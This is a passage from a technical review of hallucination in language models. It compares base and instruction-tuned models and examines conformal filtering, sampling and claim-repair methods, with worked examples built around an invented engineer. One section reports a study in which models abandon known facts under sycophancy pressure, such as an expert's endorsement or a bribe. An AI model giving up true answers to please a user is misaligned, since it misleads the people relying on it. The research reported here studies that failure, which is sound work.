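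Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, reached the more favourable conclusion that tuning reduces hallucination. They ran paired significance tests between base and tuned versions of models ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, 37 models in all. Every metric differed significantly on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and all but two did on FaithDial, which requires a chatbot to stick to a supplied passage. However, p-values don't give the size of a difference, and these results can't supply a starting accuracy for the gain formula.

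The choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues found that tuning helped every model on TruthfulQA but none on TriviaQA. Tuning will therefore appear to help when factual accuracy is measured with TruthfulQA alone, but show little or no benefit when TruthfulQA is averaged with trivia. Writing a biography from memory is more like answering trivia than avoiding a misconception, so the trivia result is probably the better guide to what a filter would receive.

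Model scores also depend on the metric. Kulkarni and colleagues noticed that Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their scores on a metric based on similarity to the source text. The models scored higher when judged by GPT-4 or by Critic, a classifier trained to spot unfaithful dialogue. Kulkarni and colleagues treat these two metrics as more reliable. GPT-4 agreed best with human labels on average, but Critic did no better than chance on HaluEval, a benchmark outside the dialogue data it was trained for.

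### Size, pressure and position in the answer

Instruction tuning may help larger models and harm smaller ones. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested whether 56 open models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters would give up known facts under pressure. Each item offered a true answer and a plausible false one. They kept an item only if the model preferred the true answer and had produced it in at least one of 20 free attempts. The prompt then pushed the false answer, for example by attributing it to an expert or offering a bribe.

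They measured a model's initial preference as a margin:

S₀ = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

The model switches to the false answer when the push is larger than this margin. An expert's endorsement caused a switch in 55% of trials. Prompts that endorsed no answer but mentioned something like the user's profession caused a switch in fewer than 1%.

In 17 of 23 matched pairs, the tuned model was more robust than its base against the kind of pressure that hurt it most. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Below 7 billion parameters, the median harm where tuning hurt was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the median benefit where it helped was 0.09.

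Tuning worked mainly by widening the margin by which models preferred the truth. Tuned models were not detectably more resistant to a push relative to the spread of their own margins. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, tuning widened the margin only modestly and appeared to make the models easier to push, so it often brought no net benefit.

This was a multiple-choice test on facts the models already knew, and most requests for a biography put no pressure on the model. The result matters for filtering when the user's question contains a mistake, because a small tuned model might repeat the mistake where its base model would not, and the filter would then have another false claim to catch.

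Model size alone does not reliably predict the error rate before filtering. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, compared four small models, and Gemma 3 4B made the most errors in every language although it was not the smallest. In answers with at least one non-factual claim, 68% of its claims were non-factual, compared with 42% to 47% for the other three. In Chakrabarti's biographies, 53.6% of Llama 3.2 3B's claims were supported, compared with 47.5% for the larger Qwen3-8B.

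Prompts affect factuality even more than tuning does. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) measured the factual precision of one tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B, on six sets of prompts. Precision was about 60% on two of them and 22% on Factory-Hard, a set chosen to be difficult. A verifier that passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, as in the earlier examples, would keep 62% of the claims at 60% precision and 36% at 22% precision. The leaderboard studies found no effect of tuning on factuality close to that difference.

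Six Qwen3 models also made errors more often later in the biographies they wrote, as Llama 3.1 8B did. Chakrabarti fitted a straight line to each model's errors by position to estimate the error rate at the start and how much it rose by the end. The last two models in the table are above the size limit for small models.

| Qwen3 model | Error at the start | Rise by the end, in points | Rise relative to the start | Claims per answer | Answers with no claim |
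|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 90.4% | 2.7 | 3% | 4.5 | 3.1% |
| 1.7B | 82.5% | 7.1 | 9% | 6.4 | 0% |
| 4B | 56.6% | 24.3 | 43% | 7.3 | 1.6% |
| 8B | 40.6% | 17.7 | 44% | 7.1 | 12.5% |
| 14B | 21.7% | 15.2 | 70% | 8.3 | 14.1% |
| 32B | 20.3% | 22.3 | 110% | 7.9 | 10.9% |

Chakrabarti uses the relative column to argue that reliability gets worse with scale. But measured in percentage points, the 4B model deteriorates most, and the 0.6B model barely deteriorates because almost everything it writes is wrong from the start. At the end of the answer, the 32B model's error rate is about 43%, compared with 93% for the 0.6B model. The 32B model is more accurate at every position, so a filter would have less to remove from its answers.

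A Claude model with web search labelled the claims behind these figures, and Chakrabarti did not have people check the labels. The models also all appear to be post-trained, so the table doesn't show whether base models deteriorate in the same way.

### Errors that post-training can add

Further training can also teach a model new mistakes. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer. If the model reaches the correct answer, "Mount Everest", through a false statement about the mountain's height, training reinforces the false statement too.

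Atmakuru and Goyal collected such false statements from six models, four of them small by this report's definition, and turned each into a multiple-choice question. They compared how often the model picked the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded it. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set, which earned no reward. The effect was no weaker in the smaller models. For Qwen3-4B, the rate rose by 5.85 points on questions about stories and 3.19 points on trivia.

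Models retained false statements they had later corrected about as well as those they had left uncorrected. The effect was strongest on hard questions, possibly because this kind of training gives extra weight to rare successes. A common safeguard, which penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, reduced the effect by only about half a point.

The change in abstention may matter more for a filter. When one of the options was "None of the above", models chose it 7.23 points less often after training that rewarded the false statement. A model trained this way may assert things it would previously have left out, which would produce more text and more errors to remove.

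The study compares stages of post-training, not base models with tuned ones. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that picks a false option would not necessarily write it unprompted. Their evidence makes it plausible that a tuned model contains false claims its base lacks, but it doesn't show how many would appear in a biography.

Training on accurate text doesn't guarantee accurate output either. *FLAME* (2024) found that tuning a model on biographies written with the help of retrieved documents made its output less factual, even though those biographies were more factual than the model's own. One explanation is that such examples train a model to state details it hasn't learned.

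### Why the two kinds of text are hard to compare

In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), the rows marked "Base" appear to be instruction-tuned models before the paper's extra training. Anyone collecting base-model scores from published tables could easily include figures like these by mistake.

To get answers from a true base model, researchers usually put a few example questions and answers in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) did this with Llama 65B, a large base model, and noted that the tuned Llama 2 models it used for comparison tended to add extraneous content. The examples show the base model how long an answer should be and what to include. A tuned model given only the request lacks this guidance, so part of any difference between the two models comes from the prompts.

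Formatting affects how much usable text is left to filter. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) screened answers for problems such as stopping in mid-sentence, without judging their accuracy. The screen usually discarded less than 4% of the tuned models' answers but up to 24% of the base models', with the highest rates when the example answers had no formatting markers. If a claim-level filter runs after a screen like this, its retention figures don't count the answers already discarded, which are a large part of the base model's losses.

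The two versions may also end their answers with different markers, as the pre-trained and tuned Gemma 4 models do (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). If the software is set to stop at the wrong marker, the model may keep generating text after the answer, and the filter would then count that text too.

Base and instruction-tuned models should also be compared using the same decoding method, because it affects how tightly errors cluster and therefore how many sentences a filter keeps. In Chakrabarti's small test of Qwen3-0.6B on 32 prompts, a claim was 1.07 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim under ordinary random sampling. The ratio rose to 1.43 when the model always chose the most likely next word.

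Differences in answer length would distort the comparison even if both versions had learned the same facts. On the straight line for Qwen3-8B, the average error over a whole biography is about 49%. Cutting every biography off at the halfway point would lower it to 45% without any change to the model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* found that whether later claims are more or less accurate depends partly on the subject, so no single correction for length would work for every subject. Comparing claims from the same part of answers of similar length would be safer.

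Refusals can raise a model's precision, the share of its claims that are true, without adding knowledge. Suppose both versions of a model know 40 of 100 people well, with 80% of the claims about them true, and 60 people poorly, with 20% true. If each answer has the same number of claims, a version that answers every prompt has a precision of 44%. If the tuned version declines half of the poorly known people, its precision is 54%. Comparing only the prompts that both versions answered would remove this advantage, but would also exclude many of the hardest prompts, where a filter has the most false claims to remove.

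Refusals can greatly change how models rank on hallucination. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted how often five large hosted models recommended software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate as a share of the packages mentioned (5.02%), but the lowest as a share of all responses (2.15%). It had refused 31.5% of the prompts, and each refusal counted as a response without an error.

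Developers sometimes train models to hedge or refuse. Google's Gemma 4 report states that including examples of this behaviour improved factuality metrics without harming other metrics. This may help users, but it does not mean that the tuned model has more factual knowledge than its base.

The filter may also fail to check hedged claims. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) excluded sentences from checking if they had no named entity, contained a question mark, or used a word such as "I" or "we". These rules suit encyclopedia-like text. But if a tuned model wrote "I believe Anton Verbeek was born in Delft in 1921", the sentence would go unchecked because it contains "I", while the same claim from a base model without "I believe" would be checked.

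Sentences with nothing to check also inflate sentence retention. Suppose a base model writes ten sentences with one claim each, and a tuned model writes six such sentences plus an introduction, a question to the user and two closing pleasantries. If half the claims are true in both cases, the verifier used above passes 55% of them. If the filter leaves uncheckable sentences alone, it keeps an average of 5.5 of the base model's ten sentences (55%) and 7.3 of the tuned model's ten (73%), although claim accuracy and claim retention are the same for both.

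A vaguer answer can also look better than a specific one. If the base model writes that Verbeek was born in Delft in 1921 and the tuned model writes that he was born in the Netherlands in the early twentieth century, each statement counts as one supported claim. If the models were guessing, the vaguer statement would be much more likely to pass. Neither precision nor retention measures this difference, so a comparison would also need weights like CORE's.

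### What the gain formula predicts

Suppose that all these differences are controlled for and that 50% of a base model's claims are true. Depending on the recipe, tuning might raise this to 55% or lower it to 45%. The table shows what the filter would do in each case, again assuming that the verifier passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The last column again assumes that each sentence contains three claims with independent errors and that the filter deletes a sentence if any claim fails.

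| | Error before | Error after | Points removed | Share of the error removed | Claims kept | Sentences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, less accurate | 55% | 21.4% | 33.6 | 61% | 51.5% | 14% |
| Base | 50% | 18.2% | 31.8 | 64% | 55% | 17% |
| Tuned, more accurate | 45% | 15.4% | 29.6 | 66% | 58.5% | 20% |

The filter helps the least accurate version most when improvement is measured in points, but the most accurate version most when it is measured as a share of the original error. Two papers with identical data could therefore report opposite conclusions about whether base or tuned models benefit more.

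The disagreement follows from the formula. If k is the share of claims kept and f the share of false claims that pass, the relative reduction in the error rate is

1 − f/k

If the verifier is better than guessing, a more accurate text has a higher k and therefore a larger relative reduction. The gain in points is largest when about 32% of claims are true, so if both versions are above that level, the more accurate one has the larger relative reduction but the smaller gain in points.

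If both models are below this threshold, the absolute and relative reductions in error are larger for the same model. For example, 8.7% of Qwen3-0.6B's biography claims are supported, compared with 13.4% of Qwen3-1.7B's. With the same verifier, the filter would help the larger model more by both measures, removing 28 percentage points of error (32% of its original error), compared with 21 points (23%) for the smaller model.

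The same thing happens within a single answer. Qwen3-8B's error rate rises from 40.6% at the start of a biography to 58.3% at the end. After filtering, the derived rates are 13.2% and 23.7%. The rise shrinks from about 18 points to 10.5, but the relative rise grows from 44% to 80%. Filtering cuts the error rate at the end of the answer by more than half, but someone using the relative measure could conclude that it made the end worse.

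The error left after filtering and the share of claims kept are more useful for choosing between two models than either measure of improvement. In the table, the more accurate tuned version does best on both, although filtering narrows its accuracy lead over the base model from 5 points to 2.8.

All of this assumes that the verifier works equally well on text from both versions, which nobody seems to have tested on matched small models. If the more accurate tuned version wrote vaguer claims, and the verifier passed 30% of its false claims instead of 20%, its error rate would go from 5 points below the base model's before filtering to about 3 points above it afterward (21.4% compared with 18.2%). An experiment on matched pairs would therefore have to measure the verifier's mistakes separately for each version.

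## Filtering to a chosen error rate with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-6 Luna

A precision–retention curve shows how precision and retention change with the threshold, but a user who wants at most one bad answer in ten still has to know which threshold will give that rate on new prompts. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) choose this threshold using a small calibration set of answers whose claims someone has already labelled true or false. Their method, conformal filtering, is based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives error guarantees without assumptions about how the model works.

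The guarantee applies to whole answers. A filtered answer counts as correct if the labels support every remaining claim, so an answer with nine true claims and one false one is incorrect. A target of 90% means that at least 90% of filtered answers should be correct, which is much stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be correct.

### A threshold from ten labelled answers

The filter scores every claim in each calibration answer and keeps only those above a threshold, so the lowest threshold that leaves no false claim in an answer is the score of that answer's highest-scoring false claim. An answer with no false claims has a threshold of zero. The filter then sorts the thresholds of all n calibration answers from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

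k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the error rate the user accepts and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose ten calibration answers have thresholds of 0, 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.91. For a target of 80%, α is 0.2, and 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 rounds up to 9. The ninth threshold is 0.68, and filtering at that level would leave a false claim in only the tenth answer.

Suppose the filter is applied to the biography of Anton Verbeek, the invented engineer, and its claims have these scores: his nationality 0.95, his profession 0.93, the bridge that won him the medal 0.75, his birth 0.72, the wrong year for the medal 0.60, the move to Canada 0.50 and the family of bakers 0.40.

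| Target | Position | Threshold | Verbeek claims kept | Unsupported claims among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0.55 | 5 of 7 | 1 |
| 80% | 9 | 0.68 | 4 of 7 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.91 | 2 of 7 | 0 |
| 95% | 11 | none | 0 of 7 | 0 |

At a 90% target, all that remains of the answer is that Verbeek was a Dutch bridge engineer. At 95%, the rule would use the eleventh threshold, but there are only ten, so the only safe course is to delete everything. With ten calibration answers, the highest possible target is 10/11, or about 91%. A target of 95% needs at least 19 calibration answers, and 99% needs at least 99.

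The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new prompt and the calibration prompts were equally likely to come in any order, as when they are all random draws from one source. The Verbeek answer has its own lowest safe threshold, which is unknown because nobody has labelled the claims. Under exchangeability, that threshold is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in a ranking with the other ten. It therefore has a 9/11, or 82%, chance of being no higher than the ninth-lowest of those ten, in which case the filtered answer contains no false claim. In general, the chance of a correct answer is at least 1 − α and, if no two thresholds tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

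The guarantee holds however good the scores are, even if they are random. But with random scores, false claims would often score near the top, so the threshold would be very high and little text would remain. The quality of the scores determines how much text the filter must remove to meet a given target.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, a large model. They scored each claim by generating five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many supported it. They labelled the claims for 50 prompts from each of three datasets themselves, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier studies. On biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, while the filter kept around half the claims. The share rose by about 15 points on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, where the filter removed a quarter of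 the claims, and by a similar amount on the competition problems in the MATH dataset, where it removed about a tenth.

Filtering can leave little more than basic facts. GPT-4's biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore covered his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian. At a target of 80%, the filter kept only his years of birth and death and the statement that he was a political activist from Bessarabia.

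A user can also choose a looser standard that allows some false claims to remain. Mohri and Hashimoto tried accepting a biography if at least 70% of its remaining claims were true, and required higher shares for the other two datasets. The filter then removed fewer claims, but they found the gain small.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The target is an average over prompts. If half the prompts are about famous people and the filter gets 98% of those answers right, it can get only 62% right for the other half, about obscure people, and still meet a target of 80%. A user who asks only about obscure people would see an error rate of 38%.

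It is also an average over possible calibration sets, although in practice someone labels one set and keeps using the resulting threshold. In the example with ten answers, the threshold is too low for the 80% target if nine or more of the ten come from the easier 80% of answers, which has a 38% chance of happening. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Some of that variation must come from the test halves, which also had only 25 answers.

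Exchangeability fails whenever the text changes between calibration and filtering. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, filtered answers from small models, including Qwen3-4B, with thresholds calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 claims. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. With Qwen3-4B, some scoring methods still met the target, but only by deleting most of the true claims, and the same methods behaved differently with Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM2 360M. A threshold calibrated on a base model's text therefore guarantees nothing for the instruction-tuned version, so each version needs its own labelled answers.

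In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones. Correctness dropped sharply as the proportion of false claims grew. They then put false claims into the calibration answers as well. When a quarter of the claims in both sets were replacements, the filter met its target again but removed every claim from many more answers. When the calibration set had too few replacements, the filter still fell far short of its target, and a user can't know the right proportion in advance.

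### Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-6 Luna on three sets of questions

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, from October 2026, applied conformal filtering to Llama 3.1 8B, a small instruction-tuned model, and GPT-6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where each HotpotQA question requires facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Each model searched a collection of Wikipedia text, then decided whether to search again, up to a limit of three searches. It then wrote an answer from the passages it had found and split the answer into claims.

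To score a claim, the filter multiplies each passage's similarity to the search query that found it by the passage's similarity to the claim. A small model that turns text into vectors computes both similarities. The claim's score is the highest product over all the passages. If a passage has a similarity of 0.8 to its query and 0.9 to the claim, the claim scores at least 0.72.

Similarity is a weak test of truth because it measures whether a passage and a claim are about the same thing, and the passage can still contradict the claim. The sentence that gives 1967 as the year of Verbeek's medal would be almost as similar to a claim with the wrong year as to one with the right year. False claims can therefore score high and push the threshold up.

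The experiment used 60 questions from each dataset. Results are averages over 100 random splits of the same 60 answers into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B at the five target error rates on the two datasets where the losses from filtering differed most. Full support is the share of non-empty answers in which every remaining claim is supported.

| Target | Natural Questions: non-empty coverage | Claims kept | Full support if non-empty | TriviaQA: non-empty coverage | Claims kept | Full support if non-empty |
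|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 64.8% | 100% | 100% | 66.8% |
| 80% | 82.5% | 62.2% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 75.5% | 78.0% |
| 85% | 62.7% | 43.6% | 80.4% | 77.0% | 61.8% | 83.7% |
| 90% | 51.2% | 34.4% | 82.2% | 73.5% | 56.2% | 86.9% |
| 92.5% | 40.7% | 24.7% | 86.3% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 21.0% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 60.2% | 39.1% | 94.6% |

Both models paid the most at the 95% target:

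| Model and dataset | Full support before filtering | Non-empty coverage at 95% | Claims kept | Full support if non-empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 64.8% | 21.0% | 11.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65.3% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 70.9% | 38.7% | 27.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81.4% | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8% | 60.2% | 39.1% | 94.6% |
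| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85.3% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

Of 100 answers Llama 3.1 8B gives to questions from Natural Questions, about 65 are fully supported before filtering and 35 contain an unsupported claim. After filtering at the 95% target, about 19 are fully supported, 2 still contain an unsupported claim, and 79 are empty. Removing claims can't make a fully supported answer unsupported, so the filter must have emptied at least 46 of the original 65 while reducing the number of answers with an unsupported claim by 33.

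The tradeoff is much better on TriviaQA. Filtering reduces the number of fully supported answers from about 67 in 100 to 57, and the number of bad answers from 33 to 3. Llama's starting accuracy is nearly the same on both datasets, so the gain formula alone would not predict such a difference. The difference must come largely from how well the scores separate supported claims from unsupported ones.

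Part of the coverage lost at the 95% target is due to the small calibration set. With 30 answers, the 92.5% target uses the 29th threshold and the 95% target uses the highest, which is the score of a single claim, the best-scoring unsupported claim in all 30 answers. Moving from the 92.5% target to the 95% target cut Llama's coverage on HotpotQA from 72% to 39%. With 99 calibration answers, the filter could have used the 95th threshold and ignored the four highest.

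Even the highest of 30 thresholds is too low if all 30 calibration answers come from the easier 95%. The probability of this is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so about one in five users who labelled 30 answers would get a threshold that misses the 95% target on new questions. Most of the others would delete more claims than they needed to.

The labels are another weak point because each model labelled its own claims. At the 95% target, a single high-scoring true claim can set the threshold if the model wrongly labels it unsupported. Self-labelling also makes the two models hard to compare. On Natural Questions, Llama labelled 86% of its own unfiltered claims as supported, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Luna. Llama may have been more accurate on these questions, or it may have labelled claims more leniently.

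The original tables report two decimal places, which is more precision than 60 questions can support. Coverage of 21% means about six non-empty answers in each test half, so the difference between 91.5% and 89.1% full support on Natural Questions is too small to be meaningful. The gap in coverage between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, however, appears with both models.

The same two researchers had run a similar experiment a month earlier, in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using a fixed search loop instead of letting the model decide when to stop. In that experiment, Llama's coverage at 95% was 32% on Natural Questions, 22% on HotpotQA and 51% on TriviaQA. When the model decided when to stop, coverage was lower on Natural Questions and higher on the other two. Neither study was designed to isolate the effect of the search method, and with samples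 this small, the differences could be due to chance.

### Why an empty answer counts as correct

An answer with no claims left counts as fully supported because it has no claim that could fail. The filter needs this convention to guarantee a target of 95% for a model that often writes answers whose highest-scoring claim is false. In such an answer, any threshold that removes the false claim also removes every other claim, so only the empty answer is safe.

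As a result, Llama's overall rate of fully supported answers on Natural Questions at the 95% target is about 98%, but empty answers account for 79 of those 98 percentage points. Only 91.5% of the non-empty answers are fully supported. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which applies to empty and non-empty answers together.

GPT-4o-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, gave a more extreme result in the earlier experiment. On Natural Questions, 70% of its non-empty answers were fully supported at the 80% target. That share peaked at 74% and fell to 72% at the 95% target, while coverage dropped from 65% to under 10%. Stricter filtering produced more empty answers without making the remaining ones noticeably more reliable, yet the overall rate, which includes empty answers, reached 96%.

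Non-empty coverage also has a weakness, because it counts an answer that has kept only one trivial claim. To address this, Chen and colleagues propose taking the answers that contained enough correct information to settle the question before filtering and measuring the share that still do afterwards. The Verbeek biography at the 90% target would count as non-empty, but it would fail this test if the question was which medal he won.

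### When deleting one step breaks the next

Conformal filtering treats each claim as true or false on its own. In a mathematical solution, each step relies on earlier ones, so deleting a true step can leave a later one without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir et al., 2025) gives an example from a problem about points on a straight line. The model wrote two expressions for the slope, set them equal and solved for the unknown. The ordinary filter removed the errors later in the solution, but it also deleted the second expression and kept the step that set "these" equal. The remaining steps were all true, but the reader could no longer follow the argument.

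They therefore set a stricter standard, coherent factuality. A list of steps meets it if each step follows from the question, the steps before it and accepted background knowledge. To apply this standard, they have GPT-4o draw a graph of which steps depend on which. At each possible threshold, the filter drops the steps that look too risky and every step that depends on them. Calibration works as before, except that the remaining steps must meet this standard as a whole.

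Calibrating on the connected chains avoids deleting more text than the user's target requires. Running the ordinary filter first and then deleting any steps left without support is simpler and also produces coherent solutions, but it often overshoots the target because the second round of deletions comes after calibration. The best version of chain calibration also adjusts each step's score according to the scores of the steps that depend on it.

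On MATH problems, the method kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of them at 85% coherent factuality. GPT-4 wrote these solutions, and a replication used Llama 3.1 70B. Both are large models, so the figures don't show how many claims the filter would remove from a small model's solutions. If a small model makes more mistakes early in a solution, the filter has to remove more claims, because it removes everything that depends on a mistake.

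The coherent solutions also helped GPT more when Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave it the filtered solutions and asked it to fill in the gaps. At a 95% target, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% with the coherent solutions, but only to 26% with solutions from the ordinary filter.

The method doesn't work for biographies. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw dependency graphs for them, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because most facts about a person don't follow from one another. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for solutions with many steps.

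### Sampling an answer that is likely to pass

A filter can only remove parts of the answer it receives, even if the model would have written a better one on a second attempt. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) instead generate 20 answers to each prompt and choose among those that look reliable enough, without editing any of them. A posterior is a probability distribution updated on new information. Here, it is the model's distribution over answers, updated on the information that the answer scores well.

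Another model rates each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct if the earlier claims are. The product of these ratings is the score of the whole answer. Four claims rated 0.95 give 0.81, and ten give 0.60, so a long answer needs higher ratings to pass. The system discards answers below the threshold and picks one of the rest at random. It also always has the option of abstaining, to which Emmenegger and colleagues gave a starting weight, β, of 0.1. If a is the share of sampled answers that pass and e is the share that pass but contain an error, the chance of returning an error is

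(1 − β)e / (β + (1 − β)a)

Suppose 8 of the 20 answers pass and 2 of those 8 contain an error. Then a is 0.4 and e is 0.1, and the system returns an error 20% of the time, abstains 22% of the time and gives a correct answer 59% of the time (figures are rounded, so they sum to 101%). If no answer passes, it always abstains.

The method averages this chance over the calibration prompts, adds 1/(n + 1) as a margin for the new prompt, and chooses the lowest threshold at which the total is no more than α. As the threshold gets stricter, it may reject a good answer and temporarily raise the chance of error, so the method uses the highest chance that each prompt reaches at the current threshold or any stricter one.

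Emmenegger and colleagues compared this with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. Llama 3.3 70B, a large model, wrote the answers, GPT-4o scored the claims and GPT-5.4 labelled them. The filter worked on whole sentences, and the prompts asked for short sentences containing one fact or step. Both methods met their targets.

Sampling was clearly more useful on mathematics. At targets of about 60% and above, the filter left a very high share of solutions without a correct final answer. Sampling degraded less, and at stricter targets its solutions were more often complete when it did not abstain.

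The results for biographies were less clear. GPT-5.4 rated them for completeness, fluency and helpfulness, and the sampled biographies scored higher when abstentions were excluded. With abstentions included, the filtered ones scored higher, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography above a statement that the model didn't know the person. Excluding abstentions, the sampled biographies contained more claims but were slightly more likely to contain an error.

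The filter removes some claims from nearly every answer, while sampling leaves answers to easy prompts at full length and abstains on hard ones. A reader who can use a partial biography may prefer the filter. Sampling is better for proofs, where a partial answer is often worthless, provided the model solves the problem in at least some of its attempts.

In practice, a system would probably generate answers one at a time until one passed. Emmenegger and colleagues tested this with a limit of 50 attempts, and the method still met its targets if it abstained at the limit. The main method also met its targets on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, and replacing GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the scorer made little difference to how useful the solutions were. Either way, a small model has to write many answers to each prompt, and in these tests a hosted model still had to score them.

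## Deleting, rewriting or generalising an unsupported claim

A filter that only deletes claims also discards the correct parts of a failed claim. The claim that Anton Verbeek won the Kessel Medal in 1964 has the right medal and decade but the wrong year. Given the article that dates the award to 1967, a system could delete the claim, correct the year, or generalise the claim to "in the 1960s". Correcting keeps the most detail but can introduce a new error, while generalising is less likely to do so because it keeps less detail. Neither helps with the claim about a family of bakers, because the article contains nothing about Verbeek's parents that could support a correction or a vaguer version worth keeping.

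### Deletion and two kinds of repair on 916 answers

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares deletion with two ways of repairing a claim. The experiment used RAGTruth, a benchmark of model responses (answers, summaries and descriptions) written from supplied sources, with unsupported passages marked by human annotators. A detector built on Llama 2 13B flagged 916 of 2,700 responses, and the annotators had marked errors in 740 of those. A rule-based program split the 916 responses into 7,926 claims. The verifier, Qwen2.5-32B, then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and 3,014 claims fell below 50%.

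The simplest treatment deletes all 3,014 failed claims. Replacement swaps each failed claim for the source fragment that overlaps with it most, and deletes the claim if the fragment fails a check. Generated repair uses Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to rewrite the claim, and falls back on replacement and then deletion if the rewrite fails. The check looks for numbers, dates and names that don't appear in the source, then runs the verifier again on the edited text. In generated repair, Qwen2.5-7B produced 1,686 rewrites, of which 913 passed. Source fragments replaced another 459 claims, and the remaining 1,642 were deleted.

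Three larger models then judged the results, counting an answer as hallucinated if they found at least one unsupported passage in it.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Replacement | Generated repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Hallucinated answers, judged by Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucinated answers, judged by Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
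| Hallucinated answers, judged by Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Generated repair lowered the rate by 28 points according to Qwen, 21 according to Llama and 1.5 according to Gemma, which flagged nearly every answer. All three judges still ranked the treatments in the same order, with deletion leaving the least unsupported content and generated repair the most.

Differences in answer length may explain much of that ranking. One unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer, and answers averaged 6.9 claims after generated repair but 5.4 after deletion. If every claim had the same independent chance of failing, Qwen's verdicts would imply that 73% of claims were supported in the untouched answers, 86% after deletion and 86% after generated repair. Llama's verdicts would imply 75%, 82% and 84%. These estimates are rough because real errors cluster, but they suggest that the repaired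 answers were about as accurate per claim as those left after deletion.

The amount of text kept is a poor measure of its quality. One answer described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements. Replacement swapped this for a sentence from the source: "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." The new sentence is supported and nearly as long, so it counts as retained text, but it has nothing to do with the ambiance. Replacement worked better on a claim that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported only the prison term. Deletion removed the whole claim, while both kinds of repair kept the prison term.

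Repair also keeps more of the answer than deletion does when the verifier is wrong. Among the flagged claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human annotations, only 40% overlapped a passage marked as unsupported. The system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which the annotators had found no error. Across those 176 answers, deletion kept 74.6% of the text and generated repair kept 90.0%. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed.

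Judged by Qwen, generated repair left hallucinations in 47.5% of summaries, about 7 points more than deletion did. The gap was about 14 points on question answering. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were complete, fluent or helpful. The study doesn't name the models that wrote the RAGTruth answers or separate the results by model, so readers can't tell whether text from weaker models is harder to repair.

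### Rewriting claims that were right

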